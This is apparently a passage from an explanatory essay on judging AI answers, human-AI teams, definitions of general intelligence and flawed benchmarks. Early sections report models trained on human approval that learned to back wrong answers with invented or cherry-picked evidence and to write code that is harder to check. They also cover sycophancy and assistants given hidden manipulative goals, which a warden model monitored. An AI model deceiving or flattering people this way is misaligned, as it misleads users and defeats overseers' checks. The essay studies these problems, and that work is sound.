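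After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On the story questions, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one kind of training and from 47% to 70% with another. On programs, it rose by 18 percentage points. Even if people had accepted every right answer to the story questions, the first kind of training would have reduced how much more likely they were to approve a right answer than a wrong one from 2.4 times as likely to 1.5 times.

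The models had learned to support wrong answers with invented or cherry-picked evidence from the story. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe that had detected flaws almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write bad code, but it did no better than chance on these unintended errors.

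The programming result is slightly less surprising than it sounds, because the reward in training depended only on whether programs passed the two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people checking programs wrote only two or three simple tests on average. The models were also small and the time limits short, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current products.

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, may do the most damage when the user is already mistaken. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. On questions that contained a misconception, the less sycophantic model gave the more accurate answer 68% of the time and the other model 23%. On open-ended questions, there was no significant difference.

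*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that how readily a model changes factual answers under pressure doesn't necessarily predict how much it will flatter people about their work. A judge who has seen a system stick to a fact under pressure shouldn't assume that it will be frank about the judge's own essay.

Arguing with a system is also a weak test of its answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) distinguishes regressive sycophancy, when a model abandons a right answer under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, when it abandons a wrong one. If a system gives up 30% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones when challenged, it is only 1.4 times as likely to stand firm on a right answer as on a wrong one (a Bayes factor of 0.7 ÷ 0.5).

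### A second model that warns the user

One possible defence is to have another AI system watch for manipulation. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people talked to AI assistants about four decisions, such as which of two candidates to hire or which fund to invest in. Some assistants had a hidden goal, such as selling a poor fund with a high fee. For half of the participants, a weaker model called the warden read the conversation and could send them private warnings. It couldn't block anything or see the assistant's private reasoning.

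Without a warden, participants made the decision the manipulative assistant wanted 65.4% of the time, though some might have made it anyway. Adding a warden reduced this to 30.4%. But the warden also made people too suspicious of honest assistants. For example, it sometimes mistook an honest discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user. When the assistant was honest, the warden reduced the share of participants who made the appropriate decision by 8.6 percentage points.

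A warden's value depends on how common manipulation is. If both kinds of bad decision are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when more than about one assistant in five is manipulative. It could be worthwhile at a much lower rate if manipulation does far more damage than excess caution. The study tested only assistants that researchers had told to pursue a hidden goal. A model that has learned from ratings to write convincing mistakes may show no sign of pressure for a warden to notice.

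### Why adding a person can make things worse

The participants who did slightly worse than GPT-4 were not unusual. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary:

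| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Team compared with whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but the two together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

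Part of the pattern follows from arithmetic. Suppose each question has two options, and an AI system is right with probability p. A person overrules a share d of its wrong answers and a share f of its right ones. The change in accuracy is:

(1 − p) × d − p × f

A person who overrules 60% of a system's wrong answers and 5% of its right ones will raise its accuracy by about 11 percentage points if it is right 75% of the time. But the same person will lower the accuracy of a system that is right 95% of the time by nearly 2 points, because most of the answers they overrule will be right.

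Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations from the AI made no significant difference to human–AI team performance on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same experiments and found that the average may combine two opposite effects. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. When people also learned the right answers afterwards, teams did 0.30 better, though this estimate is uncertain and the true effect could be zero. No study had compared the same task with and without such feedback, so other differences between the studies may be responsible. But judges of very hard questions usually get an explanation and no feedback, as in the experiments where teams did worse.

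### Where people still add something

Combining people's judgments with an AI's can help even when the AI is more accurate overall, because they make different mistakes. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people and an AI fact-checker whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of people was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence, and its runs often disagreed on 280 of them. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

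Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people judging the 280 sentences could see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its verdict. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear benefit overall. After people had more practice, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help.

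Other tasks have proved harder. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used questions from nine sources and improved on the AI's accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, but the AI's confidence did little to identify which ones, and it didn't help at all on questions about detecting deception.

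Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose 3,957 tasks on which both people and AI often fail, such as spotting unsafe plans or deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Groups of three people, deciding by vote, were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time. The researchers tried many rules for choosing between them, but even the best rule for each case, picked afterwards, averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two alone.

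Shi and colleagues also found that AI assistance made people worse at correcting the AI. When Sonnet suggested three possible answers, people's accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Gemini broke questions into parts and suggested answers to most of them, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Some of this may come from differences between the groups of participants.

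The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that combined doctors and AI models were more accurate than either doctors or AI alone, because the two make different kinds of errors. Berger and colleagues note that the benefit of statistically combining independent judgements is well documented, but it is much less certain when a person sees the AI's answer before deciding.

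### What a judge can do

The judge should write down their own answer, and how confident they are in it, before seeing the system's answer. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people do worse when the AI answers first, and Shi and colleagues also suggest getting the person's view first, though they didn't test it. Recchia's participants gave their own estimates first and still became too confident in wrong answers, but doing so at least preserves an opinion that the system hasn't influenced. The judge should also hide that opinion from the system, since a sycophantic system may agree with it.

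The judge should then ask what they would expect to find if the answer were wrong, and look for that. For instance, if a system says a piece of evidence is allowed in court, the judge should search for exceptions that would exclude it. A judge who can't think of anything that would count against the answer has little reason to become more confident after an hour of reading. The system can help by finding sources for both sides, preferably without repeating its verdict.

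Judges can measure how well they detect errors by having someone mix answers known to be wrong into the ones they check. Suppose a judge catches 60% of these planted errors and also finds 12 real ones. If the real errors are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, there were probably about 20 in total, so about 8 remain undetected. The estimate is rough unless many errors are planted. For example, catching 18 out of 30 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

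As in a trial of a critic, the best errors to plant are ones the system has actually made, along with the arguments it gave for them. Obvious mistakes would make the judge look better than they are, and too many would make the judge unusually suspicious. Telling the judge afterwards which errors they missed also gives them feedback that most judges lack. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before anyone uses the answers.

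Anyone proposing a way to check a system's answers should compare it with accepting every answer, and report accuracy separately for the questions the system got wrong. If people using the method are no more accurate overall than the system alone, they shouldn't replace its answers with their own. The method may still be worth using to decide which answers need a second look, if it catches enough serious errors to justify the time.

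## Choosing a criterion for general intelligence

Researchers can measure how well a judge spots errors because somebody knows the right answers. They can't check the claim that a system is generally intelligent in the same way, because people disagree about what would make it true. Most agree that general intelligence means competence across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. An examiner still has to decide which tasks count and how well a system must do them, and which systems qualify depends on which of four well-known criteria the examiner uses.

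### Reward in every environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a maze. The agent's score is:

Υ(π) = the sum, over every environment μ in E, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
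- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent should expect in the environment μ.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

Since E is infinite, the environments can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58, but 58 would be a wrong answer on an intelligence test.

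Specialists do badly under this definition. Suppose a very simple game takes 5 bits to describe and chess takes 15 (the real figure would be much larger). An agent that earns half the possible reward in the simple game and none at chess scores 0.5 ÷ 32, or about 0.016. A perfect chess player that fails at the simple game scores 1 ÷ 32,768, or about 0.00003. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue, IBM's champion chess computer, below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

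Nobody can calculate the full score. Finding K means ruling out every shorter program, and some of those may run for a very long time without producing anything. As Wentworth pointed out about checking programs, no procedure can tell in every case whether a program will ever stop. An examiner can only estimate the score, for example by testing the agent in randomly generated environments. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test.

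The score also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to describe the environments. In a language with a built-in command for chess, chess might take 4 bits and the simple game 14. The chess player would then score about 2,000 times as much as the other agent. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, but each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. Legg and Hutter accept that the choice of language can change the ranking, though they expect it to matter little for highly intelligent agents if the language is simple.

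Critics object to the choice of weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that an agent can be best on average only for one particular way of drawing problems at random. If no way of drawing them is objectively correct, it is hard to see how any agent could be universally intelligent. Legg and Hutter aren't sure people would score very highly, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses.

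### Learning, levels and ten abilities

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 defining intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. Suppose two systems start with the same knowledge and reach the same skill at an unfamiliar card game, one after 20 games and the other after 20 million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains that, in Chollet's view, enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason.

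This makes the examiner's job harder. To judge a good score, the examiner needs to know what the system learned before the test, and the developer may be the only one who can find out. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to require as little prior knowledge as possible.

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded systems by what they can do, regardless of how they learn. Their 2023 scheme, Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), separately rates depth, or how well a system performs, and breadth, which is either narrow or general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the levels of depth. A "Competent" general system performs as well as the median skilled adult on most tasks. An "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is a narrow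 Virtuoso. Systems from around 2024 reached only "Emerging", the lowest general level.

"Most tasks" is imprecise until someone lists the tasks to be counted. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel also object that generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes the five levels of breadth they propose instead.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do supply a list. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 points, and the total is the "AGI score":

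| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

A total score can hide a missing ability. If ten abilities are each scored out of 10, a system that gets 9 for everything scores 90% overall, and so does one that gets full marks for nine abilities and zero for the tenth. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding the scores lets excellence in one area make up for a complete absence in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would give the first system 90% and the second zero. That seems too harsh,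 because a deaf person might also score zero for hearing, and nobody would conclude that they had no general intelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100% as AGI, so a system missing any ability can't meet their definition. People may mistake a score of 90% for "nearly there". It helps that psychologists fixed the list of abilities in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that this prevents anyone from quietly dropping an ability after seeing how a system performed, but that covering ten areas is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions.

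### One system, four verdicts

Imagine a system that is better at mathematics than any person. Within a single session, it does every other mental task as well as a typical skilled adult, and it can learn a new game or software tool from a few examples. Every session starts from the same state, with no memory of earlier ones.

| Criterion | Value of the mathematics | Cost of the forgetting | Verdict |
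|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Little, because specialised environments carry low weight | Every reward that depends on a lesson from an earlier session | A score with no pass mark |
| Chollet | None, if it came from huge amounts of training | Every skill that takes more than one session to learn | Very intelligent about quick skills and hopeless at slow ones |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman, but narrow | Possibly the whole claim to be general | Competent AGI, or no AGI at all |
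| Hendrycks and colleagues | 10 points | 10 points | 90%, so not AGI |

It is unclear whether the imagined system counts as general under Morris's scheme. In the version that *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, a general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "learning new skills". The imagined system learns new skills all the time but loses them the same evening, and the phrase doesn't specify whether that counts.

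In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) doubts that a system is generally intelligent if it can't retain anything between sessions, and thinks memory should count for more than a tenth of the total. But people with severe amnesia can also lose the ability to form lasting memories. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence.

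A developer could also give the system a notebook to read at the start of each session. Reynolds regards such aids as faking memory, though people rely on notebooks too. The notebook might let the system resume a half-finished proof, but it is less likely to preserve a skill that needs months of practice. The examiner therefore has to say whether the test is of the model alone or with its notebook.

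### The lookup table

Legg and Hutter's definition puts no limits on how an agent works inside, and Morris and colleagues look only at performance. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that no amount of good behaviour is enough to make a system intelligent.

Block imagines a machine for passing a Turing test, in which a judge has a typed conversation and tries to tell whether the other party is a person. Programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and keep those in which one party always replies sensibly. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each later sentence, it finds one that begins with the whole exchange so far. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every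 reply beforehand.

The same method works for a test of any fixed length, and Block extends it to a robot whose cameras and other sensors can receive only finitely many different signals in a given time. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so that his moves are brilliant but are not evidence of his own ability.

One objection is that the table would be far too big to build. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the visible universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. If intelligence were simply the capacity to reply sensibly, any machine with that capacity would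 count as intelligent, even one that could never be built.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reports Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot's argument that Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, wasn't offering a definition of thinking. He only needed it to be true in the real world that whatever passes can think, and no lookup table that could pass exists there. McDermott himself argues that somebody could run an intelligent program on every possible input and store the results, and that we couldn't then dismiss the table as unintelligent, since it might be the same program in a faster form. But one could still say that the thinking happened while the table was being filled in.

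An examiner can accept Block's point about definitions and still treat behaviour as evidence. If a system gives sensible answers to questions nobody could have predicted, some general ability is a much better explanation than a stored list. This is inference to the best explanation, and its strength depends on the test. Success on 500 published questions is weaker evidence than success in open-ended conversation, because the answers to the questions are easy to store and nobody could store every possible conversation.

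The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, agrees that we infer intelligence in this way but thinks the inference currently fails for computers, because it has to take account of everything we know about the source. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they would need to look harder if they knew that convincing imitations were common. Maudlin thinks good answers from an unaided person are strong evidence of intelligence, while the same answers from a machine built to produce them are much weaker evidence. That seems right, and it gives the examiner a reason to look for evidence against the rival explanations, but it doesn't show that such evidence could never be enough.

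### Whether current systems already qualify

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in which Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks answer yes. They take a generally intelligent system to be one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a person can. They argue that we should judge AI as we judge people, whose general intelligence we infer from what they say and do without examining their brains. They also argue that a machine needn't be perfect or good at everything, since no individual person is.

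The authors sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers, according to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The expert tier includes winning gold medals at olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. The authors thought that language models had reached the expert tier and that few people ever reach the superhuman one.

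Some critics think the authors apply their own definition inconsistently. When they discuss whether AI needs a body, they call it anthropocentric to expect a machine to move, and point out that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't diminish his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story replies at Daily Nous that the authors had already defined general intelligence by human abilities, some of which involve controlling a body.

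Will Conner, in the same discussion, asks whether general intelligence also requires a system to form new goals and pursue them. Chen and colleagues admit that language models don't do this unprompted, but they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when somebody asked. Conner objects that the example may show that something can be intelligent without initiative, but it doesn't settle whether something can be *generally* intelligent without it.

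In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro object that high scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) don't show that a system can cope flexibly with the real world. In a summary quoted in *AGI has NOT been achieved* (2026), Capraro adds that general intelligence originally meant robustness, generalisation and reliability, and that identical outputs can come from very different processes. Better tests could help settle the point about benchmarks, which is factual, but no test of behaviour alone could settle the point about processes, which is closer to Block's.

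In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and language models are not comparable black boxes. We have no full account of how human minds work, but we know that language models learn by statistical optimisation to predict the next piece of text. Vannacci thinks this explains the models' behaviour without reference to intelligence.

This argument seems weak, because knowing how a system was trained doesn't tell us what it learned to do. Bergen says nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. And if neuroscientists explained everything people do in terms of cells and chemistry, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

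A few critics go further and say AGI is impossible. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that building it would require modelling systems that mathematics can't adequately model. But developers train AI systems on examples without first writing down a model of the mind, so it isn't obvious that they need one. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the models have substantial understanding in limited areas but lack a body, a stable internal state and the ability to keep learning.

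Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of criterion. Marcus also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which gives GPT-5 only 57%, partly because of the model's memory. Chen and colleagues set no memory requirement. They also reject counting slow learning against a system, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Chollet, however, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

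### One property or many

Summing up a person's intelligence in one number makes some sense, because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work. The pattern may not hold for machines anyway. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics but none for storing memories, which an examiner would not have guessed from the mathematics score alone.

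Easwaran doubts that general intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. People are clearly more general than calculators or thermostats, but some animals and artificial systems, including companies and Wikipedia, may have ranges of ability too different from people's for either to count as more general.

In the table of ten abilities, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on every ability, so it ranks higher however an examiner weights them, unless all the weight goes to abilities where they tie. But whether GPT-5 ranks above a teenager who has a normal memory and is poor at mathematics depends on how much weight the examiner gives to memory. More testing can make the ten scores more accurate, but it can't determine what the weights should be.

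The purpose of the test can often supply the criterion. A university that wants proofs could already use a system that is good at mathematics but forgetful, while a company that wants someone to run an office for a year could not. The examiner can ask whether the system will do the job, and leave open whether it is generally intelligent. The examiner should write down the tasks, the pass mark and the help allowed before seeing any results. Otherwise a developer can make the test easier to suit a system's strengths, and a sceptic can make it harder each time a system passes.

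## Running a test of general intelligence and reading the result

A test marked against known answers can't measure knowledge beyond that of its writers. Suppose specialists write 100 questions and get five of their own answers wrong. A system that knows the subject perfectly will score 95, while one that gives the same answers as the specialists, including the five wrong ones, will score 100. And if two systems both know everything on the test, their scores won't show which knows more.

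One way round this is to replace the answer key with something else, such as a person, an opponent or a proof checker.

### Taking a machine for a person

In the Turing test, the interrogator doesn't need to know any answers, only to recognise a human being. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the three-player version that most scholars regard as standard. They recruited 126 students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. If interrogators couldn't tell the two apart, they would pick the machine in about half the games.

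| System | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% |

The character was a shy 19-year-old who used slang, mostly replied in fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much about the world. ELIZA was there to show that interrogators could spot a weak machine, which they usually did. Some thought it was the human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude.

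Playing the character doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, though it can't have made the model more intelligent. Interrogators mostly made small talk, and tested knowledge or reasoning in only about 12% of games. They were right more often when they judged someone human for *not* knowing something than when they gave most other reasons. A system that knows more than any person therefore has to hide that knowledge to pass. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system is, and that intelligence is only part of that.

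A pass is still good evidence that a system can hold a short, unscripted conversation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) repeated the test in Finnish, which the researchers had expected to be harder for the machine. Judges were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Thirty-six games are too few to rule out that judges had a modest ability to tell the machine from a person.

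The AI researcher Andrew Ng wants to change what the test measures. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), he proposes a "Turing-AGI Test" because, he argues, the public takes AGI to mean a computer that can do most or all knowledge work.

### Questions with expert answers

Question sets demand the most from the examiner, who has to know every answer. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* by collecting very hard academic questions from specialists and discarding those that leading AI models could already answer.

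Removing the questions that models can solve makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong answers in the key. Suppose specialists submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key. If the models solve 80% of the sound questions, only 190 sound ones remain, along with nearly all of the faulty ones. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

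*HLE-Verified* (2026), which set out to measure and correct such flaws, cites an estimate by the research organisation FutureHouse that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are likely wrong. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had specialists review 308 apparent errors and flawed items across six question sets. Only 19 were mistakes by the model. The question or its official answer was faulty in 194 cases, and the marking was faulty in 95. One marking program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key listed √6P/18, which is the same number.

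After these corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics part of *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The new score probably overstates the model's ability. The reviewers looked only at questions that the model had seemed to get wrong on every attempt in an earlier run, and they removed 86 of the 202 physics questions. Removing failed questions would raise the score even if no answers were re-marked, since the original 47.3% is about 96 right answers out of 202, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be 83%. The reviewers also could not catch questions on which the model's wrong answer had been marked right because it matched an error in the answer key.

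The evidence from CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is better. Specialists reviewed 56 of its 70 problems regardless of how the model had done, and worked out the answers themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 87.5% on the 54 problems they kept, compared with a published score of 32.3% on all 70.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had similar trouble. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that 135 problems had been corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the total.

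Scores then approached the maximum, reaching 94% by September according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd had predicted 32% by the end of the year. Researchers call a test saturated when the best systems score too close to full marks for it to separate them. A year earlier, in *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI had used repeated attempts to estimate how many problems the models of the time could solve at all. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach may have been faulty.

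Leaked questions can also inflate a score. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 hardest private questions and their solutions, while Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. An examiner can compare a model's results on the two groups. If an OpenAI model solved 25 of the 28 but only 10 of the 20, the examiner should suspect that it had learned from the solutions or that the 20 were harder. Running a rival's model on both groups would help to tell which.

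### Puzzles and games that nobody has seen before

Another approach uses unfamiliar tasks that need hardly any specialist knowledge. In Chollet's first ARC-AGI puzzles, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be that every blue square falls to the bottom. The examiner only has to know the rule, and most people can confirm it once they see it.

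*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) traces how each version responded to progress on the last:

| Version | Task | Results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Find the rule behind a few grids | Below 20% until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | The same, with rules that combine in more complex ways | Best competition entry in 2025: 24.0% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Explore a game and work out its aim | Every leading model below 1% at the March launch |

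The competition limits how much computing an entry can use, so its results understate what the largest models could do. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports launch scores for the third version, but these predate today's leading models.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that its designers gave up fixed puzzles because even carefully made ones lose their value as developers gather training data aimed at them. The new games have no instructions, and the score depends on how efficiently a system acts compared with people. A system that needs five times as many moves as a person to finish a level has learned less from each move. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim of every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score therefore reveals a real gap, but a high score doesn't show that a system can do everything else people find easy.

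### Contests

An examiner needs to know only the rules of a contest to name the winner. Someone who can't follow a grandmaster's reasoning can still recognise checkmate, even when both players are programs far stronger than any person.

Chess organisations compare players with a formula devised by the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is:

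E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−400/400) is 0.1, so the expected score is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%. A 200-point lead gives about 76%.

Ratings can keep rising long after people have stopped winning, and nobody has to understand the winning program's moves to calculate them. If program A scores 91% against the best human players and program B scores 91% against A, B is 800 points above the humans and should score about 99% against them. By the same formula, a 73% win rate, like GPT-4.5's in the Turing test, corresponds to a lead of about 173 points over people at seeming human.

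Adding up leads in this way assumes that skill lies on a single scale, which isn't always true. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any professional, in 14 of 15 games using a trick another program had discovered. A rating also measures skill at only one game. To test general ability, an examiner would need many different contests, including some in games invented for the test. Contests would still miss much of what intelligent people do, because it has no rules for deciding a winner.

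### Problems that nobody has solved

An open problem has no answer key that could leak or contain errors, so the examiner needs another way to recognise a solution. Some problems ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, like the factors of an RSA number. Epoch AI has a collection of these, each with its own checking program. But most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement instead, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The checking programs can also be wrong, and Epoch removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs might have missed correct solutions. Finally, no system can solve a problem if the object it asks for doesn't exist, which Epoch estimates is the case for 10% to 40% of the collection.

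Adamczewski and Bloom therefore used Lean. They took 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and asked AI systems to prove or disprove each one. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved 3%, and the other four systems solved none.

People and AI systems elsewhere soon did much better. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release. But those efforts had different budgets, and some may have had human help, so the total isn't a score for any one system.

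Announced successes, such as OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's famous unit distance conjecture in May 2026, show that AI can sometimes solve a very hard problem, but not how often, because developers rarely say how many other problems they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". A fixed list of problems provides the denominator, though requiring a Lean proof may understate a system's ability if it finds the right argument but can't formalise it.

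Even a correct solution doesn't show how original the work was. Bloom, who chose the problems, warns that a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method, one that everyone had overlooked. Solving none of the problems is no evidence against general intelligence, since generations of mathematicians failed too.

### Making a past discovery again

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed testing a system by withholding an answer people already know. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested in February 2026 training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911, then seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis said that a system that could do this would be AGI.

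In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) expects language models to fail Hassabis's test. Einstein had too little data to find the theory from patterns, and he couldn't have deduced its axioms, because deductions start from axioms. Zahavy argues that he needed abduction, the invention of a new hypothesis to explain something puzzling, and that language models have no mechanism for it. The test could prove this claim wrong.

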